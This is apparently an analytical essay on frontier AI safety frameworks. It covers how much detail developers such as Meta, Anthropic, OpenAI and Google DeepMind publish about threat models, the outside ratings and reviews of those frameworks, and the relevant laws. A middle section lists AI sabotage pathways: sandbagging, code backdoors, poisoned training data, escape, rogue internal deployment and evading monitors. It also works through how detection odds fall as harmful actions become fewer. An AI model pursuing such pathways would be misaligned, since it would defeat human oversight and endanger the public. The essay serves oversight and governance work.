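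Meta's assumption that harm would eventually follow is much more plausible if the loss of control is permanent than if it is temporary. If an uncontrolled system has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance over 50 years is about 64% (1 − 0.98^50). If people regain control after a month, it is less than 0.2%. Meta's definition requires that people can't regain control, but its two outcomes could be temporary. For example, a company that loses the ability to monitor a model might repair the monitor the next week.

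Anthropic comes closer to stating how bad the harm would be, because its threshold refers to the odds of a global catastrophe. If such a catastrophe would kill 100 million people, sabotage that raised its probability by one percentage point would cause a million deaths on average, putting it on the same scale as a biological weapon. But nobody can measure such a change in probability, and Anthropic doesn't say how large an increase is "substantial". Its conditions of reliance and access are more useful in practice because they focus on what a model could damage if a control failed. Meta could add the same information to each of its outcomes without having to predict the final harm.

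Developers could also test Meta's assumption against records of real failures. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning model behavior from the previous six months. If developers recorded which control failed in each case, how long they took to notice and what damage followed, they could begin to estimate how often failures lead to harm. Six cases are far too few for such an estimate, and minor failures may be weak evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened.

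## How much of the pathway to harm is published

Meta lists the controls whose failure worries it most, but not the steps a model could take to defeat them. Every developer has to decide how much detail to give about how a danger it names would happen. This is difficult because, for some threats, the details an outsider needs to check a threshold could also help an attacker.

### A scale of detail

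Seven levels of detail are enough to compare what developers publish. The examples come from the town with the lock-picking tutor.

| Level | What the developer publishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Domain | The kind of danger | Burglary |
| 2. Capability | What the model can do | A tutor that teaches beginners to open a front-door lock |
| 3. Actor and outcome | Who causes which harm | Residents with no experience commit more break-ins |
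| 4. Scenario | One course of events | A resident learns to open the lock, enters an empty house and sells the goods |
| 5. Enabling capabilities | The abilities the scenario requires | The tutor can explain how locks work and spot a student's mistakes |
| 6. Individual steps | Every task along the way | The full sequence from first lesson to sale, and where beginners usually fail |
| 7. Probabilities | The chance of success | The share of residents who manage each task, with and without the tutor |

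The next table applies the scale to chemical and biological weapons, which all four of the largest developers cover.

| Framework | Highest level reached | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Capability, plus an actor but no specific outcome | "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Actor and outcome | "terror events by non-state actors using known reference-class threats" |
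| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Actor and outcome | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" |
| Meta, version 2 | Enabling capabilities | "PhD level proficiency in the relevant sub-specialty for the threat in ..." |

Meta goes furthest, although its capabilities are very general. A reader learns that a scenario requires PhD-level knowledge but not which tasks require it.

A developer can disclose more about some dangers than others. Google DeepMind specifies no actor for cyberattacks. Anthropic's entry on sabotage gives nearly a full scenario. It describes AI systems inside a company that have "the opportunity to manipulate how their successor systems are trained and deployed" and lists the abilities they would need.

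None of the four publishes individual steps. xAI published such steps for weapons until it rewrote its framework in June 2026. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* and considered xAI's five steps the only published risk model among the twelve. They found no framework that gave probabilities for such a model. Cohere rates the likelihood of various harms from low to very high but doesn't attach those ratings to scenarios.

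### Why developers hold back

Meta is unusually open about what it leaves out. It does not give full details of the steps and tasks within its scenarios, or of the capabilities they require, while it works out "how to balance transparency and security in this regard". It gives no date for settling this question and does not distinguish between its three risk domains.

The main security argument against publishing a complete pathway is that it could guide an attacker. Even if every fact in it is already public, the developer's experts have put the facts in order, discarded the approaches that don't work and identified where people usually fail. A beginner may lack the judgment to do this. Publication is also irreversible, whereas a developer that publishes too little can add more later.

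Another argument is that detailed scenarios reveal the tests built on them. If the test questions end up in training data, a later model may recall the answers without having the ability the test is meant to measure. The problem could be worse for loss of control, because one of the enabling capabilities Meta lists is recognizing an evaluation and its purpose. A model trained on a description of the evaluation might do this more easily.

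This second argument mainly supports keeping the test questions secret. Developers could do that and still describe a scenario and the abilities it requires, as Meta already does in part for cyberattacks.

Developers are not free to publish some information. Meta notes that assessing certain catastrophic risks will require government officials with specialized knowledge, and OpenAI has a similar problem with classified information about nuclear weapons.

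### What outsiders cannot check

Unless a developer publishes the pathway to harm, outsiders cannot tell whether a threshold is based on the right capability. Suppose an attacker must succeed at all four steps of an attack. Model P helps a great deal with one step, while model Q makes success at another certain.

| Step | Without a model | With model P | With model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 100% |
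| B | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Whole attack | 2% | 10% | 4% |

P increases the chance of a successful attack fivefold, while Q only doubles it. A developer that built its threshold around step A would restrict Q and release P. An outside expert could point out the mistake if they knew the steps, but not if they had read only that the threshold concerned "significant help".

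Experts might also notice pathways that the developer has missed. Meta acknowledges that it cannot claim to have anticipated every scenario. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on their commitments to search for entirely new kinds of risk, and none scored above 10%. Secrecy makes such gaps harder to find, partly because outsiders cannot tell whether the developer withheld a scenario or never wrote it.

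Leaving pathways unpublished also deprives defenders of useful information. A hospital or laboratory supplier that knew where it fitted into a pathway could strengthen its own checks, whatever the AI developer did.

For weapons, the danger of publishing a detailed sequence of steps probably outweighs these benefits. But developers also leave out many details that would be of little use to an attacker. For example, Google DeepMind could explain what resources a "low to medium resourced" actor has, or how many deaths it considers severe, and OpenAI could specify the attacker in its High threshold for cybersecurity.

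A list of steps is probably the most sensitive part of a threat model. An overall probability comes later on the scale of detail, but "we think this scenario has a 1% chance of happening in the next year" teaches an attacker almost nothing, so the danger of publishing does not rise steadily with the level of detail. Developers probably omit these probabilities because they don't have reliable ones. The Frontier Model Forum attributes the mostly qualitative estimates in this field to uncertainty, not secrecy.

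### Sharing part of the pathway

Developers can show the sensitive details to a few outsiders. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, an outside reviewer receives a nearly unredacted version of the Risk Report and has 30 days to comment publicly. The reviewer also states whether the material hidden from the public affects any disagreement with Anthropic. This access proved useful when METR reviewed the August report, because METR could tell the public that Anthropic's private estimate was less reassuring than its published wording.

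The arrangement depends on the reviewer's independence. Anthropic excludes organizations with a financial stake in the company and wants reviewers whose success does not depend entirely on working with developers like itself. But Anthropic chooses the reviewer, in consultation with its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Governments are another possible audience. Anthropic's planned response to novel weapons includes sharing its work on the most worrying pathways with policymakers. Google DeepMind aims to tell the authorities about any model that has passed a critical level and still poses a material danger to the public. It may share test results and plans for safeguards, but it does not mention threat scenarios. By that stage it would also be too late to correct a threshold that was set too high.

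European officials may see more than the public does, and see it sooner. Developers that sign the EU Code of Practice have to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and these versions can be fuller than the public ones. The public still has to trust that officials have the expertise to find mistakes and the will to act on them.

Developers also voluntarily share information with one another, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as a way to identify risks together. This could help a company find a pathway it had overlooked, but it does little for accountability because all the participants have an interest in workable thresholds.

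A developer can instead publish the structure of a pathway without its content, as in the four-step table above. The table doesn't reveal the attack, but readers can see which step matters most, how much each model helps and whether the developer has drawn the right conclusion. If the developer later raised its threshold, it could show which percentage had changed. Google DeepMind did something similar for cyberattacks in its Gemini 3 Pro report, which described its seven-phase analysis of past attacks but not the details of each one.

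Readers who see only the structure of a pathway can check the reasoning but not the facts. A biologist cannot dispute the 10% for step B without knowing what step B is. The two approaches therefore work best together, with a public outline and a confidential version that specialists can use to check the outline's numbers. The developer could give reviewers the confidential version before testing begins, so that nobody could suspect the developer of adjusting the scenario to suit the results.

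### Does the security argument cover research automation?

The argument that publishing the full pathway to harm would guide attackers mostly fails for AI research automation. The unpublished steps are mainly facts about the developer, such as how quickly it can test a model and which decisions it leaves to AI systems, and a criminal would gain almost nothing from knowing them.

If security were the main reason for short threat models, developers would presumably describe this pathway in much more detail than the one for weapons. Google DeepMind does so to some extent, since its longest explanation of a threshold is the one for full automation of AI research. OpenAI explains why it wants an early warning. But Meta describes its scenario in one sentence, in a section covered by the same general statement about transparency and security, and none of the four developers lays out the individual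 steps.

Developers may have worked out this pathway less thoroughly because nobody has seen it happen. They may also be reluctant to publish figures that would show that their oversight is slow.

Most of the real secrets in this area are not part of the pathway to harm. A developer has good reason to hide its research techniques from rivals, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence, and to hide its security weaknesses from thieves. It can do both and still explain how faster research would lead to harm.

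Sabotage by a model is a harder case because the potential attacker is the model itself, and a precise published account of how monitoring might fail could end up in its training data. This risk justifies keeping the workings of particular monitors private, but it doesn't justify withholding the general steps by which undetected sabotage could lead to a catastrophe.

### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a French AI risk management nonprofit. In July 2025, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* covered an earlier round of SaferAI's ratings. Stelling and colleagues' later paper scores the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores range from 0% for a criterion that a company never mentions to 100% for exemplary treatment.

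One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked all the results for consistency. The researchers considered only the frameworks, not system cards or other documents, and published the quotations and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores.

Risk identification makes up a quarter of the total score. It covers how well a company classifies known risks, whether it searches for unknown ones, and its risk modeling, which means working out how a risk could turn into harm.

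| Company | Risk identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 26% | 34% |
| Meta | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 16% |
| G42 | 17% | 24% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 11% |
| Amazon | 11% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 18% |
| Naver | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 18% |

The order is quite different for risk modeling alone. Meta leads with 41%, followed by xAI with 31%, and the other ten companies score between 4% and 29%. OpenAI comes first in risk identification partly because it scored 63% for its coverage of known risks, where it divides the dangers of autonomy into several capabilities. The company that explains its pathways best does not come first in either column of the table.

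Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. For risk identification, the result is 47%, almost three times the median score. Much of the detail missing from a typical framework therefore already appears in at least one competitor's.

### The AI Safety Index

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The safety frameworks area uses SaferAI's indicators, but the experts made their own judgments. Risk identification is one of the four indicators in that area. Each expert decided how much weight to give it, and the institute doesn't publish a separate grade for it.

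The earlier grades below come from Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

| Company | Safety frameworks, summer 2025 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |

The institute credits Meta with publishing more detail on risk identification and threat modeling. It also recommends that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their thresholds more measurable.

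These grades reflect more than the published frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- in this area, although neither has published a framework. The institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. Five of the nine companies, including Z.ai, also answered a survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, though the outside experts assign the grades.

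### How far to trust the ratings

SaferAI's scores are good evidence of what is missing from the documents. When all twelve companies score close to zero on a criterion, a somewhat stricter or more generous reader would reach the same conclusion. Small differences between companies mean much less. The paper gives Meta's score for risk analysis as 27% in its tables and 30% in the text. That three-point discrepancy is larger than the one-point gap between Meta and Google DeepMind overall. The paper also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

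The scores are also out of date, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all replaced the versions of their frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed. xAI would probably score lower on risk modeling now that it has removed the steps in the pathway to harm from its framework.

Neither rating can establish that a threat model is correct. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether a company describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could score well by publishing a detailed scenario that no real attacker would follow, while another could score badly because it kept an excellent scenario confidential. A good explanation of a danger also doesn't mean that a company is prepared for it. xAI came second for risk modeling but last for risk treatment, where it scored 5%.

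SaferAI's scale also gives companies points for detail whether or not it is safe to publish. A company that withholds the steps of a biological attack loses points in much the same way as one that never says how many deaths it considers severe. A fairer rating would score these two kinds of omission separately and give credit for sensitive details that a company had shown to an independent reviewer.

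## Where the reasoning behind the threat models can be found

SaferAI scored only the frameworks, but developers publish much of their reasoning in other documents. Anthropic describes its sabotage threshold in two paragraphs of its policy, but uses about 45 pages of its February 2026 Risk Report to argue that its models are very unlikely to carry out such sabotage. To check a threshold, a reader has to find the right document and confirm that no newer one has replaced it.

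### Kinds of document

| Document | What it adds to the framework | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| System card or model report | Test results for one model, and usually whether it reached a threshold | With a release |
| Risk Report (Anthropic) | Threat models, safeguards and remaining risk across the company | Every three to six months |
| Risk report on a single model | A full argument about one danger, such as sabotage | Around a release |
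| Safeguards or preparedness report | Why the developer considers its protections good enough | With a release, or when a model may have reached a threshold |
| Research paper | The method behind a test, and sometimes the threat model behind the method | Irregularly |
| Blog post | Reasons for a new policy or a decision about a model | Irregularly |
| Legal document | Whatever a particular law requires | On the law's schedule |
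| Outside review | Objections to the developer's argument | Weeks or months later |

Anthropic says that its Risk Reports, unlike its system cards, discuss safeguards as well as models, cover all the company's activities, and give an overall rating for each danger. The wider coverage is especially useful for sabotage and automated research, where the danger may arise before a model's release. The August 2026 report, for example, covers an unreleased model that Anthropic calls only "Model 2".

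Risk Reports can also reveal failures. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that the chats had gone unfiltered for eleven months. The blogger thezvi (2026) had doubted the value of these reports but admitted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this was wrong, because Anthropic had revealed a lot it did not have to, some of it alarming. That praise assumes the company is not leaving out the worst of what it knows.

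The February report explains how Anthropic chooses which threat models to prioritize. It looks for threats that are likely and could do great damage, and in which AI clearly adds to what other technologies already make possible. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has a specific reason to expect AI to change that. It also considers whether work on one danger would help with others and whether warning signs would come too late. This use of past attacks might help explain why cyberattacks have no threshold of their own, since few have killed anyone, but Anthropic does not apply the criteria to the dangers it left out.

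The depth of the argument varies a good deal between threat models. The February report has about 45 pages on sabotage, 17 on known chemical and biological weapons, seven on novel ones and five on automated research. METR found the argument in the automated research section inadequate.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot study of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents inside a company operate outside its control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, so the report is a starting point for readers who want to apply one threat model to all four companies.

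### A guide by developer

| Developer | Where to look for threat models | Where to look for evidence about a model | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Reports of February and August 2026; sabotage and alignment risk reports | System cards; METR's reviews | A threat model for cyberattacks by people |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework; posts on biology and cybersecurity | System cards | The internal threat model for each tracked category |
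| Google DeepMind | Research papers; sections of its model reports | Frontier Safety Framework reports; model cards | The "reference scenarios" |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Safety and preparedness reports | Full threat scenarios |

Anthropic keeps its compliance framework for California's SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The compliance framework is the place to start for cyberattacks and for nuclear and radiological weapons, because the policy has no thresholds for them.

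OpenAI tends to explain its reasoning when it has to make a decision about a new model. In June 2025 it published a post on preparing for future AI capabilities in biology, because it expected upcoming models to reach the High capability threshold. It published its fullest account of Critical cyber capabilities in August and September 2026, when it had to decide what to do about Astra. OpenAI has no equivalent of a periodic Risk Report, so it could revise a threat model between releases without the public knowing.

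Google DeepMind puts more of its reasoning into research papers. Its framework cites *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which divides the dangers of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. It also cites *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), which helps explain the tracked capability level of that name. The paper defines stealth as the ability to reason about oversight and get around it, and situational awareness as the ability to reason about oneself and one's surroundings in pursuit of a goal. It has five tests for stealth and eleven for situational awareness.

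*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) does something similar for the cyber threshold. Google's researchers began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, drew up seven typical attack patterns, and looked for stages that require substantial resources but could require far fewer with AI. The paper explains Google's thinking much better than the single sentence in the company's safety framework does.

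However, all three papers date from spring 2025. Google DeepMind has since rewritten its cyber threshold and replaced its two deceptive alignment levels with one, so readers can't tell from the papers how much of their reasoning the company still accepts.

Meta's preparedness reports are the easiest to match with a framework, because Meta organizes its results around the same catastrophic outcomes as its framework. For Cyber 3, for example, a reader can find both the analysis of how scams work and the test results that Meta compared with it.

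### From the sabotage threshold to the evidence

Anthropic's sabotage threshold concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could use their access to make a later catastrophe more likely. The policy says little about whether current models could do this and refers readers to the Risk Reports.

The argument in those reports predates the threshold. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the company's models as of that summer, as practice for duties Anthropic might later take on. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 followed on February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 of the policy introduced the threshold. The February Risk Report then repeated most of the Opus 4.6 report's text.

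Anthropic considers three reasons why a model might cause this kind of harm. The model might pursue a dangerous goal persistently, pursue one only in certain situations, or make an innocent mistake when the stakes are high. Anthropic then makes four general claims about Claude Opus 4.6:

- Its way of training models is unlikely to produce consistent dangerous goals.
- Its tests found no such goals in this model.
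- The model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from those tests.
- The model's limited ability to reason covertly and carry out complex long-term plans would make ambitious sabotage very difficult.

Anthropic finds the first three claims convincing together, but does not think any one of them is enough to rule out dangerous goals. It then applies the general argument to eight pathways.

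| Pathway | What the model would do | Harmful actions needed | Reassurance from the model's tendencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Do poor work on safety research again and again | Many, simple | Strong |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Corrupt a few important pieces of work | Few, complex | Moderate |
| Code backdoors | Leave weaknesses for later models to use | Few, complex | Moderate |
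| Poisoned training data | Influence the goals of a successor | A moderate number, moderately complex | Strong |
| Escape | Copy itself to outside computers and keep running | Few, complex | Moderate |
| Rogue internal deployment | Keep running inside the company without permission | A moderate number, complex | Moderate |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | Undermine their research | Varied | Moderate |
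| Sabotage within governments | Distort major decisions | Many, moderately complex | Strong |

For each pathway, Anthropic describes how the harm could come about and how many harmful actions it would take. It then lists the factors that make the harm unlikely and labels each one weak, moderate or strong.

The number of actions matters because a few clear discoveries could lead Anthropic to restrict the model, modify it or watch it more closely. Suppose reviewers notice 2% of harmful actions. A model that needs 200 such actions has only about a 2% chance of escaping notice (0.98^200), but one that needs three has a 94% chance. A pathway with many actions would also require a consistent goal, which Anthropic thinks its tests would have found. For pathways with few actions, Anthropic relies more on the difficulty of each action.

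Some of the pathways come with rough estimates of the damage. Anthropic thought that deliberately poor work would probably at most quadruple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard, because people still took part in all the critical areas of research. It expected human involvement to provide less reassurance as AI took over more of the work.

Anthropic also judged that a model escaping would have less potential to cause catastrophic harm than most of the other pathways. This kind of argument was missing in 2024, when Anthropic demoted its replication threshold to a checkpoint without publishing the threat model behind the decision.

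Anthropic concluded that the overall risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible". It acknowledged that its case was weaker for a model that pursues a dangerous goal only in certain situations, because the result depends on which situations the tests include.

METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the report. It agreed with the overall rating but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also said that its confidence came partly from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

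Because the report predates the threshold, the two do not match exactly. The threshold includes sabotage that someone deliberately directs, but Anthropic excluded threats in which intentional human wrongdoing plays a central role. Anthropic narrowed the gap in August by including a separate claim that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" was low.

Anthropic comes closest to defining a "substantial" increase in the odds of a catastrophe in a footnote to the February Risk Report. The footnote gives an example of the kind of increase Anthropic has in mind when it prioritizes this threat, which is a proportional increase of 50% or more. Sabotage would, for instance, have to raise odds of 2% to at least 3%. The threat model in the Sabotage Risk Report has no such figure.

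In August, Anthropic reorganized the argument around eight claims, the first being that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The assessments of individual pathways shrank from about ten pages to two. This makes it clearer which assumptions the whole argument depends on, but leaves less room to explain why any particular pathway is unlikely. Anthropic also raised its risk rating from very low to low, as The Next Web reported.

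### Redactions and outside review

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic may redact a Risk Report for reasons including complying with the law and protecting intellectual property, public safety or people's privacy. The company aims to briefly explain each redaction.

Intellectual property is the ground for redaction most open to abuse, because almost any detail of how a company trains its models could help a rival. In the Sabotage Risk Report, Anthropic said it had removed commercially sensitive text only where the public benefit of publishing it did not justify the cost. The policy's list of grounds includes no such condition. Under the policy, outside reviewers are instead asked to judge whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's.

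In a formal review, reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive it. Anthropic can withhold only what it must to obey the law or preserve its legal rights. It can divide the report among several reviewers, as long as every section goes to at least one of them. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret, but can otherwise publish any concerns they have about the report or Anthropic's conduct.

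In practice, the terms have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions while Anthropic checked the review. A veto is still hard to reconcile with the freedom that the policy promises formal reviewers, but the formal rules were not yet compulsory because Anthropic had not concluded that it had crossed the AI research threshold.

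Jurkovic and colleagues also had limited access. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Five days before it appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with others, including Hugging Face.

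METR's November reviews followed different terms. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. This is better because readers at least learn that something is missing. But giving reviewers deeper access also gives a company more to redact. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the pace of research, whereas the October reviewers, who had seen much less, had nothing redacted.

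### What the law requires developers to publish

The main laws require developers to publish a framework or a summary of one, but not a complete threat model. They reserve some of the most useful information for officials.

| Law or code | For the public | For officials |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A framework that describes how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds; a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model | Summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule; critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
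| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where the public needs them to assess or reduce systemic risks | The full framework, and a report on each model that includes the results of risk modeling |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours |

The two state laws apply these duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California allows these developers to redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

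The EU's AI Office should receive the fullest account of the reasoning behind the threat models. The Code asks developers to build scenarios for the risks they identify and to report the results of their modeling to the office. The public summary needs only a high-level description of the results and the safeguards.

California's rule on internal use covers much the same danger as Anthropic's sabotage threshold, since it requires developers to consider the risk of a model evading oversight. Their summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the law does not require developers to publish them. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover internal models, so they give the public information it would not otherwise have a right to see.

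### The cost of scattering the reasoning

Keeping the reasoning outside the framework lets a developer correct an argument as soon as it has new evidence, without waiting for its board to approve a new policy. A framework that included 45 pages on sabotage would also be hard to use.

The main drawback is that the threat model can change while the framework stays the same. The pilot sabotage report of October 2025 listed nine pathways, including one in which a model leaks the company's secrets. The report of February 10, 2026 listed eight and omitted that one. Version 2.2 of the policy was in force throughout, so its changelog does not record the decision. Dropping the pathway may have been sensible, but a reader would discover the change only by comparing the two lists.

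Anthropic's current rules do not fully solve this problem. Each Risk Report must discuss noteworthy changes to Anthropic's safeguards, its decisions to use new models internally, and changes to its safety roadmap, but it does not have to list changes to its threat models. California's law has a similar gap. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days, but this requirement does not apply when it revises the reasoning in a separate report.

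Commitments can also appear outside a developer's policy. Anthropic promised in its system cards to write sabotage reports for its more capable models, and someone who followed only its policy would not have known about the promise. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records that on February 10 the company changed "all future models" in that promise to "all future frontier models", a small change made to match the original promise in an earlier system card.

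Readers also have to watch for corrections. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview came out on April 7, and the company revised it three days later. One correction clarified that Anthropic had stress-tested a key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. The company recorded the change openly, but anyone who had only the first version would have thought the evidence was stronger than it was.

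Reviewers and the public may be reading different versions of the same report. METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, one from February 11 and another it received on March 3. When METR published its reviews, it still expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble the March 3 version.

To follow the sabotage threshold through 2026, a reader would need the policy, the Sabotage Risk Report, METR's review of it, the February Risk Report, the April update on Claude Mythos Preview, the August Risk Report and METR's October review. The August report alone is 186 pages long. Journalists and legislators are unlikely to read all this, and even specialists could easily rely on an argument that Anthropic has since replaced.

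Developers could fix much of this without moving the reasoning back into their frameworks. Next to each threshold, they could link to the document with the current threat model, give its date and list what has changed since the last version. Anthropic has done part of this in its August report, which has sections on the changes to its thresholds for AI research and novel weapons, although the weapons section came almost three months after the May revision.
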